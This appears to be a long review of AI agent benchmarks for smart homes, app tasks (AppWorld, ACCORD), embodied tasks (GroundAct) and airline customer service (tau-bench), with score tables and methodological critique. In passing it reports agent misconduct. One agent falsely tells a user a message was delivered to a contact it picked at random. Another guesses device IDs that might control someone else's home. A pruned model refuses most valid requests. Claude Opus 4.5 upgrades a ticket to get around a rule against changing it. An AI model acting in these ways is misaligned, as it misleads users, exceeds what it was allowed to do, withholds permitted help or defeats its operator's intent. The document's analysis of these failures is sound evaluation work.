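The benchmark scores each command by the final state of the devices. If the request was to dim two lamps to 40 percent, both must have a brightness of 40 at the end, but the model may dim them in either order or recover from a mistake on the way. All devices the request didn't concern must also stay exactly as they were, since otherwise a model could pass by dimming every lamp in the house. Su defined the meaning of a command as a change in the world, and this rule makes the test cover the whole change. There is no partial credit, so dimming only one of the two lamps scores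 the same as doing nothing.

An automation, such as locking a door at ten tonight, has no immediate effect to inspect, so the benchmark checks its trigger and stored actions. It uses GPT-5 to grade answers to questions about the home and to judge whether clarifying questions were reasonable. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5 in 98 percent of 200 sampled cases.

Each model takes the test in two settings. In Direct Reasoning, it receives the complete state of the home, including every value and service, and writes its whole answer at once. It can't look anything up or correct a rejected call. The second setting, Environment-Interactive Agent, is closer to how a real assistant works. The model starts with only the rooms and a list of devices. It has to query the home for current values and available services, and it sees the result of each command before sending the next.

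The table gives success rates in percent, first with the complete state and then with querying.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explicit command | 95.3 / 94.0 | 90.7 / 93.3 | 91.3 / 94.0 | 79.3 / 87.3 |
| Several devices or conditions | 81.2 / 84.4 | 73.2 / 81.2 | 78.8 / 78.0 | 60.8 / 52.8 |
| Ambiguous request | 72.7 / 92.0 | 61.3 / 91.3 | 78.0 / 84.7 | 65.3 / 85.3 |
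| Scheduled automation | 70.7 / 64.0 | 68.7 / 68.7 | 65.3 / 49.3 | 52.0 / 64.0 |
| Follow-up in a conversation | 87.5 / 88.5 | 84.0 / 85.0 | 85.5 / 86.5 | 80.0 / 85.0 |
| Remembered preference | 88.0 / 86.0 | 77.0 / 80.0 | 75.0 / 74.0 | 68.0 / 74.0 |
| Question about the home | 94.0 / 88.0 | 85.0 / 92.0 | 95.0 / 91.0 | 89.0 / 94.0 |
| Average | 83.5 / 85.2 | 76.7 / 84.1 | 80.9 / 79.6 | 69.5 / 75.5 |

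Stronger models have come out since, so the differences between rows are now more informative than the absolute scores. The scores also don't measure how often an assistant would fail in daily use, because some of the explicit commands deliberately contain filler words and self-corrections ("the bedroom sensor, no, wait, the living-room sensor"), and the mix of tasks doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request.

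### Every humid room except the hallway

One request in the benchmark asks for all fans and air conditioners to go on in rooms where the humidity is above 60 percent, except for the hallway. Suppose the home looks like this (the readings are invented):

| Room | Humidity | Devices | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 68% | fan, off | turn on the fan |
| Bathroom | 74% | ceiling fan with lamp, both off | turn on only the fan |
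| Bedroom | 63% | fan, on; air conditioner, off | turn on the air conditioner |
| Hallway | 71% | fan, off | none |
| Study | 60% | fan, off | none |
| Living room | 55% | air conditioner, off | none |

An agent that has to query the home first finds the humidity sensors and reads all six. Four rooms are above 60 percent. The study is at exactly 60, so it doesn't count, and the exception removes the hallway. In the remaining three rooms, the agent needs every device that can work as a fan or an air conditioner. That includes the bathroom's ceiling fan, which HomeEnv files under a category of its own. It then checks which of these are already running and sends three commands:

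```
kitchen_fan.turn_on
bathroom_fan_light.fan.turn_on
bedroom_ac.turn_on
```

The agent passes if these three are on at the end and everything else is unchanged. It fails if it misses the exception, reads "above 60" as "60 or more", or turns on the bathroom lamp along with the fan. The request can also be unclear in ways the speaker wouldn't notice. If the bathroom were part of the bedroom and had no sensor of its own, the agent would have to decide whether the bedroom's reading applied to the bathroom too.

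### From five devices to 135

The small homes in SMH-Bench have an average of 5.5 devices and the medium ones 35. The largest has 31 rooms and 135 devices. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 90.2 percent in the small homes to 78.6 percent in the largest when it could query the home, and from 88.9 to 76.8 percent when it received the home's complete state.

Nearly all types of task got harder, but by very different amounts. With querying, Gemini's score on single explicit commands fell from 96.0 to 93.3 percent, while its score on requests for several devices fell from 95.2 to 74.0 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 still carried out 83 percent of single commands in the largest home, but its score on requests for several devices fell from 80.8 to 14.0 percent. Models can evidently find one named device among 135, but they have much more trouble finding every device that meets a condition.

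It isn't clear how much of this comes from distraction. A request for "all lights" covers far more lamps in a large home, and getting one wrong fails the task, so the work grows along with the number of irrelevant devices. All the tasks at the highest level also use the same home, which may have its own peculiarities.

### When looking things up lowers the score

Querying the home helped most with ambiguous requests, where it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 61 to 91 percent. But it made GPT-5.4 slightly worse overall and lowered its score on automations from 65 to 49 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on automations also fell by 16 points. MiniMax-M2.7's score fell from 81 to 57 percent on single explicit commands, and DeepSeek's fell from 32 to 14 percent on requests for several devices in the largest home.

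With the complete state in the prompt, a model already has the facts it needs. With tools, it also has to decide what to look up and when to stop, and a mistake early on can spoil the later steps. Three failures in the paper show how this happens:

- One agent had to start a water heater. It found the right heater and looked up the heating service, which required a mode, a quantity of water and a temperature. It then supplied only the mode, and HomeEnv rejected the call.
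- Another had to create an automation that would light the stairs and corridor whenever a sensor detected someone. It inspected the sensors repeatedly, asked for confirmation because only some seemed to be available, and never created the automation.
- A third had to prepare a reception room for guests within ten tool calls. It found four lamps, spent six calls inspecting devices and adjusted one lamp before it ran out. It never got to the air conditioning or the music.

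All three agents understood the request, but two lost track of the task while gathering information. A product reviewer would probably see those two as assistants that talk sensibly but do nothing.

### Why scheduling is so hard

*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a good explanation of the low scores on automations. Its simulator also models how devices affect a room. An air conditioner lowers the temperature gradually, and the program updates the temperature, light, humidity and air quality every tenth of a second. The simulator can also run the clock forward, so researchers don't have to wait until evening to test an evening command.

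In a test of 18 models on 600 tasks in simulated homes, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 84 percent of feasible explicit commands but only 34 to 50 percent of feasible scheduling tasks, depending on the type. GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before answering, succeeded on 86 percent of the commands and 56 to 72 percent of the scheduling tasks.

Among the models whose calls the team examined, more than 40 percent of the successes on explicit commands included an invalid call that the model corrected after reading the error message. The models were thus better at correcting mistakes than at avoiding them. They can't correct scheduled commands this way, because the scheduling tool only confirms that it has stored the plan. Suppose an agent schedules a fan to run at high speed at nine o'clock but doesn't include a command to turn it on first. If the fan is off at nine, the command fails and the agent receives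 no error.

Seo and colleagues tested this explanation by telling GPT-4.1 immediately when its scheduled commands had failed. It then repaired 55 to 67 percent of them. When they only asked it to review its own schedule, it repaired at most 18.5 percent of plans that depended on an appliance finishing, and none in which two appliances had to finish together. A real home often can't provide feedback that quickly, but an agent could test a plan in a simulator before storing it.

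GPT-5.1 was also much slower. It needed an average of 79 seconds for a feasible explicit command, compared with 23 for GPT-4.1.

Checking the final state too early can also produce a misleading score. GPT-4.1 scored 44 percent on indirect requests such as "it feels too sticky", partly because it made lamps fade over two or three seconds and the simulator measured them immediately. With a three-second delay before the check, it scored 62 percent. The instructions had called for immediate changes, so the model was wrong to use fades, but few residents would have minded.

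### Functions that misbehave

HomeEnv and SimuHome return accurate, tidy results. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (January 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and three universities, tests agents on functions more like those in commercial software. The 86 functions cover smart homes, media, messages, shopping and other areas, and their descriptions take up about 34,000 tokens of the prompt. The researchers added complications such as unusual formats, functions with confusingly similar names, advertisements among the results, and outright failures.

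One instruction to the agent is to make sure a light is on before setting its colour. When asked to make the bathroom light orange, agents looked up the lamp and sent the colour command without switching it on. Claude Sonnet 4, with its reasoning mode on, correctly handled 68.4 percent of the conversations that required this kind of step, and GPT-OSS-120B handled 89.5 percent. These percentages match 13 and 17 out of 19, so the sample was probably very small. Developers could remove the problem by having the colour function switch on the lamp.

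Other failures are harder to remove this way. In one case, a user asked for a song on the bedroom television, and the function that lists the user's devices failed with a database error. The agent should have reported the error, but it guessed device identifiers such as "4" and tried to play the song on them, which might have started music in somebody else's house.

In another case, a user wanted to text the last person who had written to them. The message history was temporarily limited to recent messages, but a smaller request would have worked. The agent instead searched the contacts, picked John Hill because he came first, sent him "Hello!" and told the user that it had delivered the message. The paper describes such false reports as occasional. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge model gave the agents an average of 3.72 for handling complete system failures but 2.77 for handling limited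 functions that had a workaround.

Irrelevant results lowered accuracy more than any other complication that the study measured this way, reducing the average across ten models from 59.8 to 47.0 percent. The paper reports this as a drop of 27.3 percent, but that figure seems to come from dividing by the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the drop is about 21 percent. In one example, the agent listed some recipes and the user asked for the fifth and seventh. The agent had lost track of which list the user could see, and it fetched two sponsored recipes that it had correctly left out.

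### Ask, act or refuse

Under the instructions in SMH-Bench, the model should act if the context leaves only one possible target, function and value, and otherwise ask one specific question. If a user says the living room is a little hot and the room has both a fan and an air conditioner, the model should ask which to use. It also shouldn't apply a command to the whole house unless the user says so.

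Models differ in how they break this rule. Given the complete state, GPT-5.4 asked a question in 60 cases where it should have acted, and acted in 25 where it should have asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the first mistake 14 times and the second 46 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made both about equally often.

The rule also leaves out what a mistake would cost. Suppose the best guess has a probability p of being wrong, a wrong action costs C, and a question costs the user q in time and annoyance. Asking is then worthwhile when

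p × C > q

A 2 percent chance of unlocking the wrong door justifies asking the user first, but a 30 percent chance of starting the fan instead of the air conditioner may not, because the user can correct that in a second. A high score on the benchmark's ambiguous requests shows that a model follows the benchmark's rule for when to ask, but people might well prefer an assistant that sometimes turns on the fan without asking.

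Clarifying questions help only if the model lacks information. Seo and colleagues let GPT-4.1 ask them about indirect requests and also gave it corrective feedback after failures, but its success rate rose only from 44 to at most 54 percent. The gain was small because the model had misunderstood what the user wanted in only 11 percent of its failures on these requests. In 71 percent, it had operated the wrong device, sent a wrong command or skipped a required step.

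SimuHome includes requests that an agent should refuse because they involve devices that don't exist, devices already running at their limit, or times that contradict each other. GPT-5.1 caught every contradiction in simple timed commands, while GPT-4.1 caught 12 percent. But when the home had no way to relieve a complaint, such as a room being too cold, even GPT-5.1 responded correctly only half the time. When asked to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that the kitchen didn't have, GPT-4.1 turned on the one in the living room.

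A model can score well on such tests by refusing too much. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, a study from Amazon's Alexa group, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) cut parts out of the small model Qwen3-4B to make it cheaper to run. After one method removed half of the model, it withheld action on 99.9 percent of the impossible requests in HomeBench, but it also refused 80.8 percent of the valid ones, up from 7.7 percent before the cuts. Tests of refusal therefore need to include valid commands as well as impossible ones, as HomeBench does.

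### Speech, lost connections and other people

HomeBench, SimuHome and SMH-Bench all give the model typed requests. In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) measured what happens when requests are spoken and software transcribes them for the model. With perfect transcripts, the model they tested wrote 82.3 percent of tool calls correctly. With three real speech recognisers, this fell to between 71.9 and 74.9 percent. Changing a number or a negation in the transcript lowered accuracy by 22 to 26 points, while comparable changes to less important words lowered it by 1 to 3. Checking a command against the schema usually won't catch an error such as "fifty" in place of "fifteen", because the command is still valid.

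Better speech recognition would solve only part of this. *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of spoken customer service, reports that 13 of the 43 failures examined in one group of conversations were logical errors, the most common kind.

These tests almost entirely leave out lost connections. In HomeEnv, as in SHRDLU, a valid command always takes effect and the record can't go out of date. The failures in *Beyond Perfect APIs* come with an error message, but a real lamp may drop off the network after the software has replied "accepted". This matters more when developers also train agents in such a simulator, as *HomeFlow* (2026) does with HomeEnv, because the agent gets no practice noticing that a valid command had no effect.

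Most of the tests also treat the household as one person. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) combines spoken requests with pictures and sound from the room, so a model may have to follow a pointing finger or work out whose room "my room" is. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the right device 95 percent of the time when the speaker named it, 76 percent when the speaker pointed, and 72 percent when the answer depended on who was speaking. People scored 98, 97 and 92 percent.

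The researchers found that when four other models failed on requests such as "turn off the AC in my room", they often hadn't looked up who lived in the home. Most of these models then either concluded that there was no such device or chose one in the room where the speaker was standing. Each feasible request has one correct device and one person asking, so the test doesn't cover households in which two people want different temperatures.

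## AppWorld and GroundAct, where the request omits the deciding fact

A user asks a shopping agent to order the items on a checklist that came by email. The agent orders everything in the cart, including three things the user had left there while browsing. The request doesn't mention the cart, and no error message appears because an order with three extra items is valid.

Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) use this example in *ACCORD* to show how much a short request leaves the agent to find out from its environment. The agent could have found the extra items with a single read action, `show_cart`, and then ordered only what was on the list. It skipped the fourth step from the living-room example, checking the current state.

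### Nine apps in one simulation

Jiang and colleagues ran most of their tests in AppWorld, which Harsh Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024. *ProST* (2025) lists AppWorld's nine simulated apps as Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, Gmail, Todoist, SimpleNote, Splitwise, a phone and a file system. Together they offer 457 operations and hold data on about 100 invented people. The agent writes a few lines of Python that call these operations, reads the output, then writes the next few lines. An average task takes almost ten calls.

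AppWorld has 750 tasks, made up of 250 scenarios with three variants each. As *HyperAgent* (2026) explains, AppWorld's tests check for both the requested changes and any unrequested ones, much as SMH-Bench does for simulated homes. The agent that ordered three extra items would fail, even though it bought everything on the list. The normal test set has 168 tasks. The harder "challenge" set has 417, which take longer sequences of actions and may involve apps that don't appear in the training tasks.

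The second test was ALFWorld, a text version of the household tasks in ALFRED. The agent types commands such as "go to fridge 1" and learns only what is at its current location.

### Never looked up, or seen and ignored

An agent's context is its input so far: the request, its own actions and their results. Jiang and colleagues call a context c "action-ready" for a write action w if c contains the facts on which w depends and w doesn't contradict any of them. These include which operations are available, which input values are right and which constraints apply.

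If the first condition fails, the agent hasn't looked up the fact it needs. The cart is one example. In another, an agent told to delete a payment card from several apps deletes it from one and never checks whether the others store it. Some agents find the right note but don't open it, and write code that assumes its format.

If the second condition fails, the agent had the fact and ignored it. Jiang and colleagues think this is more likely when the agent read the fact many steps earlier, or when it was one field in a long response. Looking up more information doesn't help then, and may make the fact easier to miss.

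The estimate of how common the two failures are comes from 30 random failed attempts in each environment. GPT-5-mini made these attempts as a ReAct agent, which repeatedly writes a thought, acts and reads the result.

| Environment | Never looked up | Seen and ignored | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 11 (37%) | 10 (33%) | 9 (30%) |
| ALFWorld | 8 (27%) | 20 (67%) | 2 (7%) |

These are small samples. With 11 cases out of 30, the true share could plausibly be from about 22 to 54 percent. Software also assigned all the labels. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled the AppWorld attempts, and a simple script labeled the ALFWorld ones by searching for certain phrases.

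The script probably overstates how often agents ignored what they had seen, because it applies that label to nearly every failure in which the agent had seen the objects it needed. These include failures where the agent picked up an apple, cleaned it and never delivered it. Such an agent may have overlooked something, or it may have run out of steps, which is a separate cause in the AppWorld labels. Both failures are evidently common, but the counts don't show which is more common.

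### How ACCORD checks an order

ACCORD adds a second agent that checks each write action before it takes effect. In AppWorld this works as follows.

1. The system intercepts the action. It recognises write actions by the type of web request they use, since operations that create, change or delete data are labelled differently from those that read it. If an environment has no such labels, a language model sorts its operations once in advance. Declaring the task finished also counts as a write action, so the check covers final answers too.
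2. The checking agent receives the proposed action, the user's request and the full history. It copies out every constraint in the request word for word and looks for evidence already in the history, such as the emailed checklist.
3. If the history leaves something open, the checker makes read-only calls. Its instructions mention almost exactly the problem with the cart: it should find out whether an action assumes an empty cart before checkout.
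4. The checker approves or rejects the action. A rejected action never reaches the app. The main agent gets the conflicting evidence, or a list of things to look up, and proposes a new action.

The checker approves an action if it can't determine whether the action is correct, and after a set number of rejections the system lets actions through anyway. These rules keep the agent from getting stuck, but they let some mistakes pass.

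The checker is not allowed to give the main agent its own opinion, because in an unfamiliar environment its guesses are no more reliable than the main agent's. Its instructions give an example of what it should do instead. The main agent is about to text two film recommendations to Christopher. The checker finds Christopher's message asking for a film by David Fincher, then opens the user's note on films and confirms that Fincher directed both.

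SayCan's success estimate also came before the action, but it covered only whether the robot could do something, not whether the user wanted it. Checking after an irreversible payment would be too late.

In ALFWorld, the checker writes a report before each action instead of approving or rejecting the action. The report covers where the agent is, what it is carrying, where it has seen each object and which places it hasn't visited. The main agent then chooses again with the report in view. ACCORD is therefore a rather different method in each of the two environments. *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) had already used a simpler version of the ALFWorld method, in which the agent itself writes down its goal, location and inventory at every step. This raised GPT-3.5's success rate in ALFWorld from 64 to 77 percent.

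ACCORD also adds a few sentences to the main agent's instructions. In AppWorld, they tell the agent to inspect content before using it and to read the list of operations for every app before starting.

### Gains, and where they came from

The table gives success rates in percent, first for the ReAct agent and then with ACCORD.

| Model | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
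| GPT-5-mini | 63.7 → 78.0 | 42.0 → 62.6 | 70.6 → 78.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1 → 92.3 | 73.4 → 84.2 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4 → 81.5 | 63.1 → 69.8 | 80.7 → 88.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | – | – | 33.0 → 40.4 |

The paper's abstract reports a 7.4-point gain in ALFWorld for GPT-5-mini, while its introduction reports the same gain for Qwen3.5-27B. Both are right, because ACCORD solved exactly eight more of the 109 tasks with each of the three models tested there. A gain of eight tasks could be luck with one model, but that is less likely with all three. The introduction also wrongly reports a 16.1-point gain for Qwen on the challenge tasks, where the results table shows 6.7.

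Jiang and colleagues tried Self-Refine, in which GPT-5-mini criticised and revised each write action without looking anything up. Its score fell from 42.0 to 40.1 percent on the challenge tasks and from 70.6 to 62.4 percent in ALFWorld. The model often made a false assumption about the environment and then confidently rejected actions because of it.

Other kinds of reflection have had mixed results. In *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested ReflAct, a method in which the agent compares its current state with its goal before acting. ReflAct raised GPT-4o's score in ALFWorld from 85 to 93 percent but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score on AppWorld's challenge tasks from 56 to 49 percent.

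Most of GPT-5-mini's improvement on the challenge tasks came from the added instructions. With the instructions alone, it reached 60.4 percent, and the checker added 2.2 points, or about nine tasks. On the normal tasks, the instructions brought it to 72.0 percent and the checker added 6.0 points. Jiang and colleagues describe the checker as the layer "where grounding actually happens", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. They didn't report testing the checker without the instructions, so it might achieve more on its own than this comparison suggests.

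Telling the agent to inspect content before acting raised its score on the normal tasks from 63.7 to 69.6 percent. Telling it only to survey all the apps first lowered the score from 63.7 to 61.9 percent, probably because an agent can't identify the facts it will need before it has chosen an action. For similar agents, the first instruction is worth trying before adding a second agent.

### What the extra reading costs

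By its tenth write action on a normal task, GPT-5-mini with ACCORD had made an average of 40 read calls, compared with 24 without it. On the challenge tasks, it had made 203 by the fifteenth write action, compared with 123 without ACCORD. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the checker uses more tokens but don't say how many.

Liu and colleagues describe a method with a similar purpose. Their agent keeps a stack of goals and checks whether the top one serves the task and is currently possible. If something is missing, the agent makes getting it the next goal. One AppWorld task was to settle the cost of a shared dinner through Venmo, and the first call failed because the agent hadn't logged in. A ReAct agent kept making unauthorised calls and failed logins until it ran out of steps. The new agent put logging in at the top of its stack, logged in and then completed the payments.

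With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, this method raised success on the challenge tasks from 8.6 to 30.7 percent. It also doubled the tokens used per task, from about 223,000 to 449,000, but the tokens used per solved task fell from 2.6 million to 1.5 million because the agent wasted far fewer attempts. GPT-4o gained only 1.4 points on the same tasks.

The trade-off is worse for a model that already succeeds most of the time. If ACCORD also doubled token use for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score rose from 73.4 to 84.2 percent, each solved task would take about 74 percent more tokens. That may still be worthwhile if the agent is spending the user's money, but probably not if it is sorting playlists.

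Fixed rules take less compute than a second agent. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a program that inspects each action and refuses any that it can't carry out validly and unambiguously. It doesn't check whether the user wanted that particular change, so such a program would allow an order for the full cart, which is valid and unambiguous.

An agent also has to check the right fact. *SafeCommit* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to delete temporary files and has stored notes describing a folder as disposable. Somebody may have started using the folder for shared results after the notes were written. Inspecting the folder can reveal this, but asking "are you sure?" may not. AppWorld largely leaves out this danger because each task runs in its own copy of the apps, where other people don't change the data while the agent works.

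### When only the user knows

An agent that checks the cart can find three extra items, but not whether the user still wants them. In such cases it may have to ask. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) rewrites AppWorld tasks so that the user holds the missing fact. In one of the 516 new tasks, the user's brother has sent a shopping list and the money to pay for it, but the amount doesn't match the total price. If the agent points this out, the user asks the brother and learns that he forgot to list a paper shredder.

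A language model plays the user. It knows the missing facts and reveals them only if the agent asks about them. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 under several conditions:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original AppWorld tasks | 85.3% |
| New tasks, with the user's facts in the prompt | 78.1% |
| New tasks, agent has to ask | 41.8% |
| New tasks, user refuses to answer | 12.8% |

In the first row, GPT-5.5 reached 85.3 percent without a checker, which shows how far models have come since GPT-5-mini. The original tasks came from only 34 of the challenge test's 139 scenarios. The best agent on the new tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7, completed only 48.6 percent of them. Most of the difficulty in these tasks came from having to ask, since GPT-5.5's score nearly doubled when it had the answers from the start.

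Agents asked only about 40 percent of the necessary questions in the tasks they failed. Some agents didn't notice that anything was missing. Others noticed but invented an answer, or asked so vaguely that the user couldn't help. Asking more often didn't solve the problem, as some of the agents that asked more questions scored lower.

### Clearing the workbench

Suppose an agent has to "clear the workbench", which has a coffee mug, a 50-kilogram cable spool and a coffee stain on it. The agent can carry the mug, but the spool exceeds its load limit, so it needs a partner to move that, and it needs a cloth for the stain. The instruction includes none of this information. In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use this example to introduce a benchmark of 16,592 tasks in simulated laboratories, offices and other places. They have since updated the benchmark with models from 2026. The agent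 reads descriptions of its surroundings, so its failures can't come from errors in visual perception.

In the attribute tasks, the agent has to compare objects. "Move the heaviest box" means finding the box v with the largest weight(v). In the tool tasks, the list of possible actions changes as the agent works. Picking up a cloth adds "clean" to the list, and putting it down removes it again. In the coordination tasks, the agent has to notice that

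weight(object) > load limit(agent)

and then use a joint command with a second agent. One model controls both agents, so they don't have to negotiate.

In one such task, Qwen2.5-7B tried to lift a 100-kilogram machine with a single agent. The simulator replied that this exceeded the agent's limit of 9 kilograms. The model repeated the command, got the same reply and soon declared the task finished. In ACCORD's terms, the model had the fact and ignored it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the joint command on its first attempt.

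This task is flawed, however, because the simulator let two agents that can each carry 9 kilograms lift 100 kilograms together. A model that added their limits might reasonably conclude that the task was impossible. The test measures whether a model tries the joint command when an object is too heavy for one agent.

Success rates for five of the 15 models were as follows, in percent.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-72B |
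|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command ("place the red cup on the kitchen table") | 95.3 | 95.9 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 89.7 |
| Stated cooperation ("A and B cooperate to move the heavy dining table") | 92.5 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 56.0 |
| Tool ("clean the dirty table") | 89.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 56.4 |
| Attribute ("move the heaviest box") | 55.7 | 70.1 | 77.8 | 41.9 | 57.4 |
| Unstated cooperation ("move the piano to the music room") | 91.0 | 91.5 | 77.5 | 84.5 | 65.4 |
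| Attribute and tool ("clean the heaviest table") | 79.4 | 74.1 | 69.2 | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| Cooperation combined with other demands ("cooperatively repair the malfunctioning television") | 53.0 | 52.5 | 32.0 | 48.5 | 28.6 |

### Does scale solve it?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem is "irreducible to scaling". According to their abstract, models succeed on 85 to 96 percent of fully specified tasks but only 29 to 53 percent when success depends on facts the instruction leaves out. The lower range matches only the last row of the table. Claude Opus 4.6 did almost as well when the instruction didn't tell the agents to cooperate (91.0 percent) as when it did (92.5 percent).

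The instructions in the last row often do mention cooperation, as in the television example, so the low scores there must come at least partly from having to combine a joint action with finding a tool or comparing objects.

Larger models also scored higher in every category within Qwen2.5, the only model family that allows a direct comparison. From 3 to 7 to 72 billion parameters, scores on unstated cooperation rose from 1.5 to 13.5 to 65.4 percent, and scores on tool tasks rose from 1.8 to 15.4 to 56.4 percent.

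The results on the attribute tasks support Wang and colleagues' view better. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored highest, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before acting, scored 41.9 percent, while the otherwise similar DeepSeek-V3 scored 56.3 percent. So more capable models have become good at noticing that they need a tool or a partner, but they aren't reliably better at picking the right object.

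Errors in the benchmark may have caused some of these failures. A language model wrote the scenarios, and the one that Wang and colleagues print in full contains several mistakes. One task is to open the heaviest steel server rack, but two racks weigh 100 kilograms each. Another refers to "the only server rack with a red LED", but there are two. Later checks may have removed this scenario, and human reviewers rejected about 18 percent of the attribute tasks they saw. But any remaining tasks where two objects fit the description would lower scores in the same category where strong models did surprisingly badly.

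There is little evidence on the newest models. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) includes 17 household tasks from ALFRED, in which agents must work from images. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini 4 each completed 13, and Anthropic's Fable completed seven. With only two to four tasks of each kind, the difference could easily change in a larger test.

### Showing the model everything

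Wang and colleagues also tested models with a complete description of the environment, so that they no longer had to explore. Qwen2.5-72B's score on tool tasks rose from 56.4 to 84.0 percent, since the description included the cloth's location. But its score on tasks with an unstated need for cooperation fell from 65.4 to 42.5 percent, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 63.0 to 54.0 percent.

They attribute this to the many irrelevant details in the full description, among which the model misses the one weight that matters. This is plausible and fits the drop in GPT-5-mini's score when Jiang and colleagues told it only to survey every app first. A complete description reduces the number of facts the agent has never looked up, but it can increase the number it ignores. However, both models are fairly old, and in SMH-Bench the effect of providing the complete state varied a lot between models.

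### Training on good examples

Wang and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen2.5 model on 1,942 successful runs by the largest. Its score rose from 0.6 to 76.3 percent on direct commands and from 1.8 to 45.0 percent on tool tasks, but only from 1.5 to 5.5 percent on unstated cooperation. They infer that the model learned to imitate actions but not to recognise when it needs help.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the trained model scored only 22.5 percent when the instruction told the agents to cooperate. It evidently also had trouble carrying out joint actions, which require both agents to reach the object, lift it, move it and put it down without interruption. The larger model had also produced the training examples with the whole environment in view, so they probably contained little searching for the smaller model to imitate.

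*WRIT* (2026) describes a method for generating training data in which each request makes the intended write action clear, but the agent can identify its target only through lookups. A checking step discards any request whose target it can't recover from the available evidence and the user's stated preference.

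## Agents tested on airline bookings, office software and phones

In AppWorld, an order was correct if it was what the user wanted. An agent that works for a company also has to follow the company's rules. A customer may want a change that the airline forbids but the booking software allows.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, tested language models in this position with *τ-bench* ("tau" stands for "tool-agent-user"). In the airline part of the test, the agent has a written policy and 13 functions, most of them for using a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The retail part is set up the same way for an online shop.

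Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one retail task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

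The benchmark scores the result by comparing the final database with the correct one. For this task, the database must show the return of the bottle and no other change, and the agent's messages must contain the numbers 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can otherwise take any course. Scoring this way is fast and objective, but it misses some violations. The policy requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" before changing anything, yet an agent that returns the bottle without asking still passes.

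### A basic economy ticket

In one airline task, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. The agent has to refuse and propose cancelling and rebooking instead. The following version uses the benchmark's real rules with invented details. The policy gives the current time as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024.

1. The customer wants to fly on Saturday instead of Friday. The agent asks for the user and reservation numbers and looks up the booking. It is a basic economy ticket without insurance, booked at 8 p.m. on 14 May.
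2. The function that changes flights doesn't check the ticket type, so the call would succeed. The agent has to apply the rule itself and refuse.
3. The agent looks for something the policy does permit. Customers can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, and this one is 19 hours old.
4. The agent describes the cancellation and the new booking, waits for a "yes", and then makes both changes.

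If the customer had booked at 10 a.m. on 14 May, the reservation would be 29 hours old. Unless the customer had insurance, the agent would then have to refuse the cancellation too, and the database should end up unchanged. The cancellation function doesn't check the time of booking either.

Yao and colleagues built some rules into the functions, such as rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, and left the agent to apply the others. To see how much the written policy mattered, they removed it from the prompt. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent on airline tasks, but only from 61.2 to 56.8 percent on retail tasks, probably because the retail rules are close to common sense. GPT-3.5 scored 10.8 percent on airline tasks with the policy and 9.6 percent without it, so it had hardly been using the policy.

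Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, found a gap in the rules. The policy doesn't let customers change basic economy flights, but it lets them pay to upgrade to a higher cabin class, where changes are allowed. The model proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight. The benchmark counted this as a failure because the answer key listed a refusal as the correct response. In the model's system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic reports that the behaviour stopped when the policy's wording made explicit that the aim was to prevent every route to a modification.

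The model had followed the written rules, so it is hard to call this a failure to understand them. But an airline that sells cheap, inflexible tickets might well object to what it did. A policy, like a request, can be underspecified. Here only the airline could explain what the rule was for, and the agent had no way to ask.

### Eight successes in a row

A customer-service agent handles the same kind of request thousands of times, so Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. Their metric pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, then

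pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

The agent would thus succeed eight times in a row only about 43 percent of the time. Programmers often use the similar-looking pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For the same agent, pass@8 is 99.999999 percent. Pass@8 is the right measure when a developer can test eight programs and keep one that works, but an airline needs the agent to issue each refund correctly the first time.

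To estimate pass^k from n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded, the benchmark calculates what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If nine of ten attempts succeed, nine of the 45 possible groups of eight leave out the failure, which gives 20 percent. This is lower than 43 percent because ten attempts give only a rough idea of the true success rate. Across many tasks with a true rate of 90 percent, the estimates average 43 percent.

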